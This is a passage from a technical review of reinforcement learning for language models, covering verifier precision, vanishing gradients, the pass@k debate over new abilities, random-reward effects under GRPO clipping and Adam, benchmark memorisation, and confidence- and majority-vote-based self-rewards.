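The zero average also gives a prediction for imperfect filters. Let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the average scores of the model's correct and wrong answers. Since all the answers together average zero, $c\,S_+ + (1-c)\,S_- = 0$. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the accepted answers is correct, and the rest are random wrong answers by the model. This share is the verifier's precision. The average update is then

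$$\pi S_+ + (1-\pi)S_- = \frac{\pi - c}{1-c}\,S_+.$$

The first update should therefore grow linearly with the filter's precision and be zero when precision equals the pass rate, as happens when the filter accepts every sample.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured this relationship on programming problems. They first trained Qwen3-4B on 300 reference solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. The model then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems. From these the researchers built training sets of 1,300 programs, with the same problems in each but different shares of programs that passed every test. They repeated the training with 23 random seeds:

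| Precision | Measured gain (points) | First-step prediction for $c=0.2$, scaled to the top row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.24 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 2.77 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 0.46 |

The measured gain is roughly proportional to precision, so wrong programs did less harm than the first-step calculation predicts. One likely reason is that a program that fails one test may still be mostly right. In a related comparison, training on programs that passed at least half the tests but never all of them, a set with zero precision, raised accuracy by 2.11 points. Programs that failed at least one test and only had to be valid code lowered accuracy by 0.10 points. The training sets also included reference solutions, and training took many steps.

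Rejecting correct answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a filter rejects correct answers at random, the ones that remain have the same average score. Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem while keeping the size of the training set fixed, and accuracy fell by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.58 points.

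This doesn't hold for GRPO, where a rejected answer gets a negative advantage. When the verifier wrongly failed a quarter of the correct programs, GRPO pushed the model away from programs that worked. The model's samples during training scored 0.608 on the true tests, compared with 0.696 with a correct verifier. The effect on held-out problems was too uncertain to compare the two kinds of error.

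A second experiment used a game engine as the verifier. Qwen3-14B wrote complete game projects, and the researchers kept those that launched without errors, added them to 111 reference projects and retrained the model. The share of its projects in unseen genres that launched without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6% after one round and 42.2% after three. With a weaker check that accepted 887 of 888 projects, the share was 8.6% after one round.

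### When the reward gives no signal

A perfect verifier is no help if all of the model's answers get the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on one prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. Using the mean reward as a baseline shows why such a bound exists. Each score is then weighted by its answer's reward minus the mean, so if the reward hardly varies, nearly all the weights are close to zero.

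The bound applies however low the reward is. In a softmax model with one correct answer and a pass rate of $c$, the average gradient on that answer's logit is $c(1-c)$. This is 0.25 when the pass rate is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when it is 0.001 or 0.999. Policy-gradient training therefore changes the model almost as little on a problem it nearly always fails as on one it has already mastered. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which the problems the model nearly always fails still contribute little.

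Razin and colleagues found many prompts with low, nearly constant rewards in three of the seven datasets in a benchmark for GPT-2 and T5, two older language models. Raising the learning rate or temperature was not enough to fix the problem, but a short phase of supervised training worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

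In GRPO the signal can disappear. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. For a problem with a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In the GRPO runs by Zhou and colleagues, 48.8% of groups gave no signal even with a correct verifier.

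An answer the model never samples is never rewarded. If the pass rate on a problem is one in a million, 8,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of finding a correct answer. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of the policy gradient can make progress. This limit can change during training, though, because success on some problems can make correct answers to others more likely.

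A developer can also extend the range of problems a model can solve by supplying worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve at all. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran GRPO, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions give the model more outside information than a reward does, because they show how to reach an answer as well as which answer is right.

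### New ability, or the same answers more often?

If training can only reward what the model already samples, it might add no ability at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points when both models had 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

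Yue and colleagues also found that the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The original assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its original did, however many attempts both were allowed.

The claim that reinforcement learning narrows the set of problems a model can solve is separate from the claim that it doesn't extend that set.

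The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the original graphs suggest. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported lead with few samples that became a deficit with more, and this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several models. Token limits also distorted the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of room on 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the model trained from it.

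But narrowing does sometimes occur. On 1,060 new problems with a 32,000-token limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their original model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the results did not support a loss. Four further GRPO runs, all from one small model, fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

Chen Yang traced the losses to a minority of problems. Most problems that the original model rarely solved became easier, but the trained model settled on one wrong answer for 2–3% of the problems the original could solve. The original model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all, a difference that uniform sharpening can't explain.

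The narrowing also depends on the training objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, which gives hard problems more weight, beat both the original model and GRPO on pass@k in seven of eight comparisons. GRPO's relative performance fell at large $k$, which the paper tentatively attributes to the high weight GRPO gives very easy problems.

The claim that training rarely extends the set of solvable problems has held up better. Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from whether a model finished its answer in time, while under looser limits, most of the gain came from being right more often. Problems that the original model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting problems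 where the reverse happened. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, just 3.5% still fit that description after Shan Yang resampled or read the answers. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so this test should, if anything, overcount new abilities.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a smaller test with a similar result. The original model solved 20 of 30 problems at pass@64, while the trained model solved 19 and none of the ten that the original had missed. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run. But longer training is one of the main replies to Yue and colleagues. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a recipe with prolonged training, extended what a model could solve on some hard programming and unfamiliar tasks but reached a plateau on others.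 On competition mathematics, though, Chen Yang found that a ProRL model was one of the two small models that fell behind.

Another reply is that, on problems with many steps, training on solvable sub-tasks can build reasoning paths that the original model lacked, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. This is plausible because gains on each step compound. If a model gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. The original model could sometimes get each step right, but it would not have found the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts.

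An experiment on individual tokens also suggests that training does more than sharpen. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Sharpening the original model's distribution over whole texts recovered none of the gain on these problems, perhaps partly because the sampler often produced repetitive or unfinished answers. Some of the gain came from ability the original model already had, since forcing it to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. With the substitutions, the original model solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so most of the accuracy gain doesn't require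 the trained model's loss of variety.

By late 2026 some researchers had stopped treating this as a yes-or-no question. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls the question ill-posed unless one specifies what the original model can already do. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved only models that sometimes reached a full solution, and knowing every individual step was not enough. Training on examples of combining steps made full solutions reachable, and large gains followed. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) adds that a model can learn to solve hard problems while forgetting easier ones, so pass@k may stay the same even when both happen.

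This conditional view fits the evidence best, at least for models of up to 32 billion parameters, which provide most of that evidence. Training with an accurate reward makes a model succeed more often on problems it already solves sometimes, and frequent success on short problems can help it solve longer ones. If the model never succeeds, the developer has to supply easier problems with known answers or parts of the solution, which adds outside information beyond the reward.

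## Random rewards and the biases of the training algorithm

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training a model with random rewards improved its accuracy at math. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The gain from random rewards is surprising because a reward for correct answers works by treating correct and wrong answers differently, while a random reward treats them alike.

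The model improved by a similar amount, though at different speeds, when the probability of a reward of 1 was 0.3, 0.7 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5. With probability 0 the model did not change, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. Rewarding a common wrong answer also helped, by 24.1 points, but this is easier to explain than the effect of random rewards, because the reward depends on what the model writes and so can push it in a definite direction.

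It also failed to help most other models. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards stayed roughly flat or got worse.

### Why coin tosses should cancel

If the reward is a fair coin toss, independent of the answer, the policy gradient is half the average score, which is zero. GRPO instead uses advantages normalised within each group. If $n_+$ answers in a group get a reward and $n_-$ do not, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the resulting advantages as

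$$A_+ = \sqrt{n_-/n_+}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{n_+/n_-}.$$

Suppose the coin rewards only the first of four answers. That answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. The opposite tosses, which reward every answer except the first, are just as likely and give the first answer −1.73 and the others 0.58 each. The two updates cancel exactly, as do the updates from every other pair of opposite tosses.

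This holds for any four answers, wherever they come from, whereas the score-function identity needs unaltered samples from the current model. With random rewards, the average gradient therefore stays at zero even with top-p sampling, old samples or division by length, as long as the tosses are new and the algorithm treats positive and negative advantages alike.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this and also calculates the gradient noise. If the model samples from its own distribution and the update averages over whole answers, the gradient from a group of four answers has covariance $0.875\,F/4$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, compared with $F/4$ for plain self-training on four answers. The missing eighth comes from groups in which all four random rewards are equal. In this ideal case, then, training on random rewards causes the same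 kind of drift as training on unweighted samples, but slightly weaker.

### How clipping can add a direction

GRPO often takes several steps on one batch of answers. To keep the model from moving too far, it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the program sampled it. Each token then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

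to the objective, where clip forces $\rho$ into the given range and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. For a rewarded answer, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops once it has grown by 20%. A token that started at 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1, but one that started at 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

On the first step after sampling, $\rho$ is 1 for every token and clipping does nothing. Before a later step, updates on other answers in the batch may have moved $\rho$ outside the range. The coin then no longer cancels:

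| Ratio $\rho$ | Push if rewarded | Push if not rewarded | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

On average, clipping pulls a token that has moved too far back towards its old probability. A token that started above 0.83 can never rise far enough for clipping to push it down, because growing by 20% would take its probability above 1. Clipping can still push it back up after a large fall, so tokens that the model was already nearly sure of have an advantage. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this bias, arguing that it amplifies habits from pretraining that were already likely.

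### How the optimiser can add a direction

The earlier calculation for Adam's first step suggests another source of bias. Keeping only the sign of a one-sample gradient moves the three-answer model's logits by (0, −0.4, −0.6) on average, which favours A, the most likely answer. This happens because C's logit usually falls a little and occasionally rises a lot, but taking the sign discards the size of each change.

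This calculation is idealised, and larger batches weaken the effect. With ten samples the average movement shrinks to about (0, −0.03, −0.05), and with a hundred to about (0, −0.01, −0.02).

The calculation also assumes that every sample makes its own answer more likely, as in plain self-training. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the developer subtracts no baseline, half the samples do this and the rest have no effect, so the bias is half as large. But with GRPO and a fair coin, flipping every toss reverses the gradient's sign without changing its size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that these advantages are symmetric around zero, so even a step that uses only the gradient's sign averages zero. The sign bias therefore can't explain the first step of the random-reward runs. Later steps are less clear, because Adam also carries momentum from earlier gradients,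 and Mao and colleagues caution that a zero-mean gradient doesn't guarantee a zero-mean step.

### Habits, memorised problems and weak baselines

A bias in the algorithm can help only if it happens to favour behaviour that raises accuracy. Shao and colleagues looked for such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training on random and other spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more.

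With code in 65% of answers, the two accuracies average to 49.4%, which matches the starting score. If both accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code to 90% would give 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would give 60.9%. More frequent code could therefore account for at most about 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained. The rest must come from higher accuracy in answers with code, answers without it, or both.

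*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Rewards for correct answers produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that the MATH-500 gain doesn't carry over to every kind of mathematics, but weaker evidence that memorisation caused it, because long chains of arithmetic differ from competition problems in other ways. Shao and colleagues' own results are also consistent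 with memorisation. Random rewards raised scores on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model, the rewards other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Some of the gain may also reflect an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a question, sharply lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training returned the model to roughly its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. In their view, a trained model should at least beat what the original can do with better prompting, which requires no training. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues attributed the gains in 2025 to heuristics in the algorithm and artefacts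 of evaluation, and found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

Memorised answers and a poor template could explain why Qwen-Math had so much to gain from a small change, but neither explains why random rewards would move the model in the right direction. That requires either a bias in the algorithm or a model that many different random changes would improve.

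### Training without clipping

Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without it and could fall with it, the opposite of what the clipping explanation predicts.

They also argue from theory that clipping provides no meaningful signal, because with their settings the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the expected correction from clipping. This argument is weaker evidence than the experiment. The unclipped part averages zero when rewards are random, and over a long run a small push in a consistent direction can outweigh much larger noise, as in the earlier example of a filter that discards every C.

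Entropy consistently fell over training with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues prove that random rewards can change the expected entropy even without clipping, through terms that depend on the square of the step size. In their example with two possible answers, entropy tends to fall if the more likely answer has a probability below 0.824 and to rise if the probability is above that. Accuracy improved in some runs as entropy fell and in others as it rose, so neither change explains the gains.

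The experiments also extend the result beyond Qwen-Math. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 training steps without clipping. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply. With clipping, it also improved, and its gradients did not explode. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, made early gains on a set of past AIME problems. On these harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated with little improvement.

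Chen and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not account for the gains, but they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in the distilled Llama's base and teacher models. They show more clearly that contamination isn't enough to produce such gains, since the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have been trained on the test problems and did not improve similarly.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, random rewards lose an expected $n(G-n)/G$ of the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given to the correct answers. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the average loss alone doesn't give strong models an edge over weak ones. They add that a strong model loses less from wrong answers being rewarded. More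 importantly, the loss is measured against accurate rewards, so a smaller loss means that the model misses less of the benefit of accurate training. It doesn't mean that random rewards help, because their average push towards correct answers is zero in every case.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

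### Identical answers and identical coin tosses

Mao and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies of the model from throughout training. Pretraining used general text, and a later stage, called mid-training, used more curated and mathematical text. Mao and colleagues took one copy from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each copy wrote four answers to each of 500 generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both copies on both sets of answers, using the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times.

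This design removes several of the suspected causes. There was no clipping of probability ratios, no penalty for moving away from the original model and no weight decay. Each step used new tosses, so the average gradient was exactly zero throughout, even though the answers came from a frozen model. The researchers measured accuracy on 200 other problems from the same generator:

| Answers written by | Model trained | Start | Mean after training | Mean gain | Best run |
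|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining copy | Pretraining copy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5% | 18.0% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training copy | Pretraining copy | 2.5% | 5.4% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5% | 27.2% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The last row is stronger evidence than the row with the 80% run, though that run is the most striking result. In the last row, 13 of the 16 runs improved and two got worse, and the mean gain is more than three times its standard error. In the row with the 80% run, the median run ended at 11.5%, below where it started, and without the best run the mean gain would be 0.4 points instead of 4.5.

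The evidence for a difference between the two copies is weaker. Of six planned comparisons, one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, when trained on the pretraining copy's answers, the mid-training copy had larger changes in score, but these included both gains and losses, so the result doesn't show that it improved more.

Updates that average zero may raise average accuracy because a model with a low score has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose a two-answer model is correct 13.5% of the time, and noise moves the logit of the correct answer up or down by 2 with equal probability. Accuracy then becomes 53.6% or 2.1%, an average of 27.8%. The same noise would lower a model's average accuracy from 86.5% to 72.2%. Both changes result from the shape of the softmax and require no information about which answer is correct.

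The scores also depend on how the models present their answers. The main scorer accepted a number in several formats and otherwise took the last number in the output. Some models answered the question, then invented another and began answering it, so the scorer could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues cut off the text where the invented question began, the pretraining copy started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and training lowered its mean score to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the answers. The mid-training copy still improved, from 14.5% to 38.4% or 39.3%. Its accuracy fell from 7.0% to less than 3% on a strict scorer that accepted only the requested answer line.

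So the gain for the mid-training copy remains after one change of scorer but not after the other. After training, the model used the requested answer marker about half as often as before and gave more correct answers without it. Perhaps it initially answered in a poor way, and almost any change led it to use a better way it already had. That would also fit Qwen-Math's low score with its chat template, though nobody has shown that the two cases have the same cause.

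### Prompts made of random tokens

The prompts had a large effect on how far the scores moved. Mao and colleagues took a copy from the end of mid-training, which started at 20.5%, and replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still reached 68.5% on real arithmetic. When they also replaced the instruction with random tokens, every run ended between 14.5% and 23%.

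However, the instruction did not make random training raise the average score. The mean final score was 17.5% with the instruction, slightly below the starting average, and 20.4% without it, almost unchanged. With the instruction, half of the runs moved up or down by more than ten points, and eight of the 32 ended at or below 5%. Without it, no run moved by more than ten points. Training on real questions was no safer, because although the best run reached 78%, the mean was 14.0% and 25 of the 32 runs ended below their starting score.

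The texts a model writes during training determine the directions in which it drifts. When prompted with mathematics, it writes mathematical answers, so random updates change how it answers mathematics questions. When prompted with random tokens, it writes something else, and the updates had little effect on its arithmetic, even though the parameters moved by a similar amount with both kinds of prompt.

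Mao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, which started at about 44%. In eight training runs that used the mathematics instruction with random tokens in place of questions, its final score ranged from 0% to 91.5%. The test problems came from a generator, so memorising a benchmark can't explain the highest scores. But the score rose in four runs and fell in the other four, and the mean gain of 6.6 points could easily be due to chance.

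### Choosing among random runs

Mao and colleagues emphasise the highest score among several runs to show what further training could bring out. The mean is a better measure of whether a model can improve without an outside signal, because picking the best run requires a test with known answers. That test brings in outside information even though the rewards did not.

Another of their experiments shows how much this matters. They trained 12 mid-training copies of OLMo-2-7B on random rewards, eight times each. Some of the results, averaged over groups of eight:

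| Copy of OLMo-2-7B | Start | Mean of eight runs | Best of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
| 13 billion | 19.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | 39.3% | 89.5% |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Average of all 12 copies | 18.5% | 22.2% | 56.0% |

On average, the best of eight runs beat the starting score by 37.5 points, while the mean run beat it by 3.7. The mean gain is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if all 96 runs are treated as independent. More runs fell (56) than rose (39). None of the 200 runs that started from pretraining copies ended at 50% or above.

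Selection would be a good way to improve a model if labels were available. A developer could train eight copies at random and keep the one that scored highest, and most of the gain would probably carry over to new problems of the same kind. Mao and colleagues prove that such a choice conveys at most three bits of information about the correct answers. Three bits are enough to distinguish a run that ended at 0% from one that ended at 78%, the range for the copy at 9 billion tokens.

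Choosing when to stop training is another form of selection. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above that level at the end. In a separate experiment, five runs received correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards for the next 450. One was at 90.5% after 100 steps and finished at 3.0%. Random rewards can thus destroy an improvement as well as produce one, and without labels a developer would not know which checkpoint to save.

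Labels also influenced the settings, because an earlier exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs helped Mao and colleagues choose the learning rate. The 13.7-point gain in the experiment with shared answers does not depend on picking a run, and it is the best evidence here that a model can improve on average when the reward contains no information. However, the gain comes from one early mid-training copy, and the copy from the end of the same stage got worse on average when it trained on real questions with random rewards.

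## Rewards from the model's own confidence and agreement

A developer without an answer key can compute the reward from the model's own probabilities, or from the other answers the model gives to the same problem. Unlike random rewards, these intrinsic rewards depend on what the model writes, so training on them can consistently shift it toward particular kinds of answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list ten of them. The five main ones need only a little notation. Let $y$ be a text of $n$ tokens, $p_t$ the model's next-token distribution at position $t$, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Then

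$$
\begin{aligned}
r_{\text{probability}}(y) &= p_\theta(y\mid x)\\
r_{\text{log-probability}}(y) &= \tfrac1n \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\\
r_{\text{entropy}}(y) &= -\tfrac1n \textstyle\sum_t H(p_t)\\
r_{\text{self-certainty}}(y) &= \tfrac1n \textstyle\sum_t D(U\,\|\,p_t)\\
r_{\text{majority}}(y) &= 1 \text{ if } y \text{ ends in the most common of } N \text{ sampled answers, else } 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

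*No Free Lunch* (2025) remarks that methods like these are not really new reinforcement learning algorithms. They keep the algorithm and swap the reward.

For the three-answer model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average push on the logit of answer $j$ is again $p_j(r_j-\bar r)$:

| Reward | Average push on A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Own probability | 0.06, −0.024, −0.036 |
| Own log-probability | 0.168, −0.052, −0.116 |
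| Exact majority vote | 0.25, −0.15, −0.10 |
| Answer key, if A is correct | 0.25, −0.15, −0.10 |
| Answer key, if B is correct | −0.15, 0.21, −0.06 |

The first three rows stay the same whether A or B is correct. The log-probability row is the entropy gradient from earlier with its sign reversed, so this reward simply trains the model to be more confident. The majority row matches an answer key that says A. (Real votes are noisier. With three sampled answers A wins 56% of the time, and with 64 about 97%.)

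On average, the entropy and self-certainty rewards don't change this model. They score the model's distribution before it samples, so A, B and C all get the same reward. In longer texts, they push the model towards openings after which its probability is concentrated on a few continuations.

Confidence in a text can also differ from agreement on an answer. The earlier model starts with a (probability 0.6), followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, or with b (probability 0.4), which has only one continuation. All four confidence rewards favour b. But if the ten continuations of a are phrasings of the same answer, a majority vote counts them together and favours a.

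### Each problem settles on its first choice

Suppose for now that training on one problem has no effect on the others. Under an exact majority vote, every step raises the leading answer and lowers the rest. Rewarding an answer's own probability has the same outcome. Write $S=\sum_i p_i^2$. The push on the leading answer A exceeds the push on any other answer $j$ by

$$p_A(p_A-S)-p_j(p_j-S) = (p_A-p_j)(p_A+p_j-S).$$

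$S$ is an average of the probabilities, so it can't be larger than $p_A$, and the difference is positive. A's lead over every other answer keeps growing until A has all the probability.

He et al. derive how fast training on the majority vote makes the majority answer more likely. If each round fully maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model at the start of that round, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the majority answer A rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over three rounds. In their experiments, each round is a single gradient step, which moves the model only part of the way to that maximum.

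On a set of separate problems, accuracy therefore approaches $m$, the share of problems for which the model's initial most likely answer was correct. The gain is $m$ minus the starting accuracy. Accuracy rises from 38% to 50% in the calibrated set from the first section, but falls from 30% to 0 in a set where the correct answer is always the model's second choice. Pass@k also approaches $m$ for every $k$.

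A developer can also reach accuracy $m$ without any training by sampling many answers to each problem and taking the most common one. So in this idealised case, training only saves the compute needed for the extra samples.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) happen to test this prediction quite closely. They used labels to pick 128 MATH-500 problems so that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most common answer was wrong on half of them. The predicted limit is therefore 50%. After 200 steps of majority-vote training, pass@1 had risen from 35.4% to 48.1%, but majority-vote accuracy had not improved.

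### The model as its own verifier

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) attributes the benefit of self-training to the difficulty of finding a model's most probable output, which is easy with three possible answers but much harder with long texts. A model can quickly compute the probability of any text it is given, but finding its most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. The model is then better at scoring texts than at producing the ones it scores highest. Training adds no information that the model did not already have, but it can store the result of a long search in the parameters, so that later users get it with little computation.

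They call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives at least $1-\delta$ of its probability to the original model's most likely texts. In practice, more than half is enough, because greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) is certain to find a single text that has more than half the probability. In the example with a and b, no text has that much, and greedy decoding misses the most likely one.

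The cost depends on how often the original model already writes its most likely text $y^*$. They measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_\theta(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which is roughly the number of samples needed to see that text once. For the three-answer model it is 2. For a text of 1,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.99 each, it is about 23,000, and at 0.9 it is hopeless. Their theory softens this by also accepting texts that are nearly the most likely.

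They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. A simple method nearly matches this bound by drawing about $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ texts per prompt, keeping the most likely one, and fine-tuning on it. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can need fewer samples for some kinds of model. In one simplified case, the number of samples it needs depends on the number of parameters instead of the coverage.

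These theorems don't establish whether likely texts tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and keeping the most likely one. This was more accurate than a single temperature-1 sample for every combination of model and task. The results were mixed when compared with greedy decoding, though each model improved on at least one task. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Accuracy fell for some models as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide to correctness or because the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Choosing by majority vote or by log-probability per token generally gave larger gains.

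Fine-tuning on the selected answers kept some of this improvement. Compared with greedy decoding, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini rose by 19% on MATH (competition problems), 12% on a logic task and 2% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with a standard error or spread of more than half that. But the researchers chose these four combinations of model and task because selection had already worked well on them, and they reported the best checkpoint of each run, so labels influenced the results somewhat.

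### Gains before the collapse

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) showed that the most common of several sampled answers is more accurate than a single one, and suggested fine-tuning on the results. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 540-billion-parameter Google model this way. According to *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023), the model wrote solutions at temperature 1.2, and the researchers kept those whose answers matched the majority. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K, from 78.2% to 83.0% on a reading test, from 90.0% to 94.4% on elementary science and from 63.4% to 67.9% on a test of logical inference.

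*TTRL* (2025) used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning and trained on the test problems themselves. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, the most common answer serves as the label, and GRPO trains on 32 of the 64. Each benchmark gets a separate run, so the model adapts to the same problems it will be tested on, though it isn't given the correct answers.

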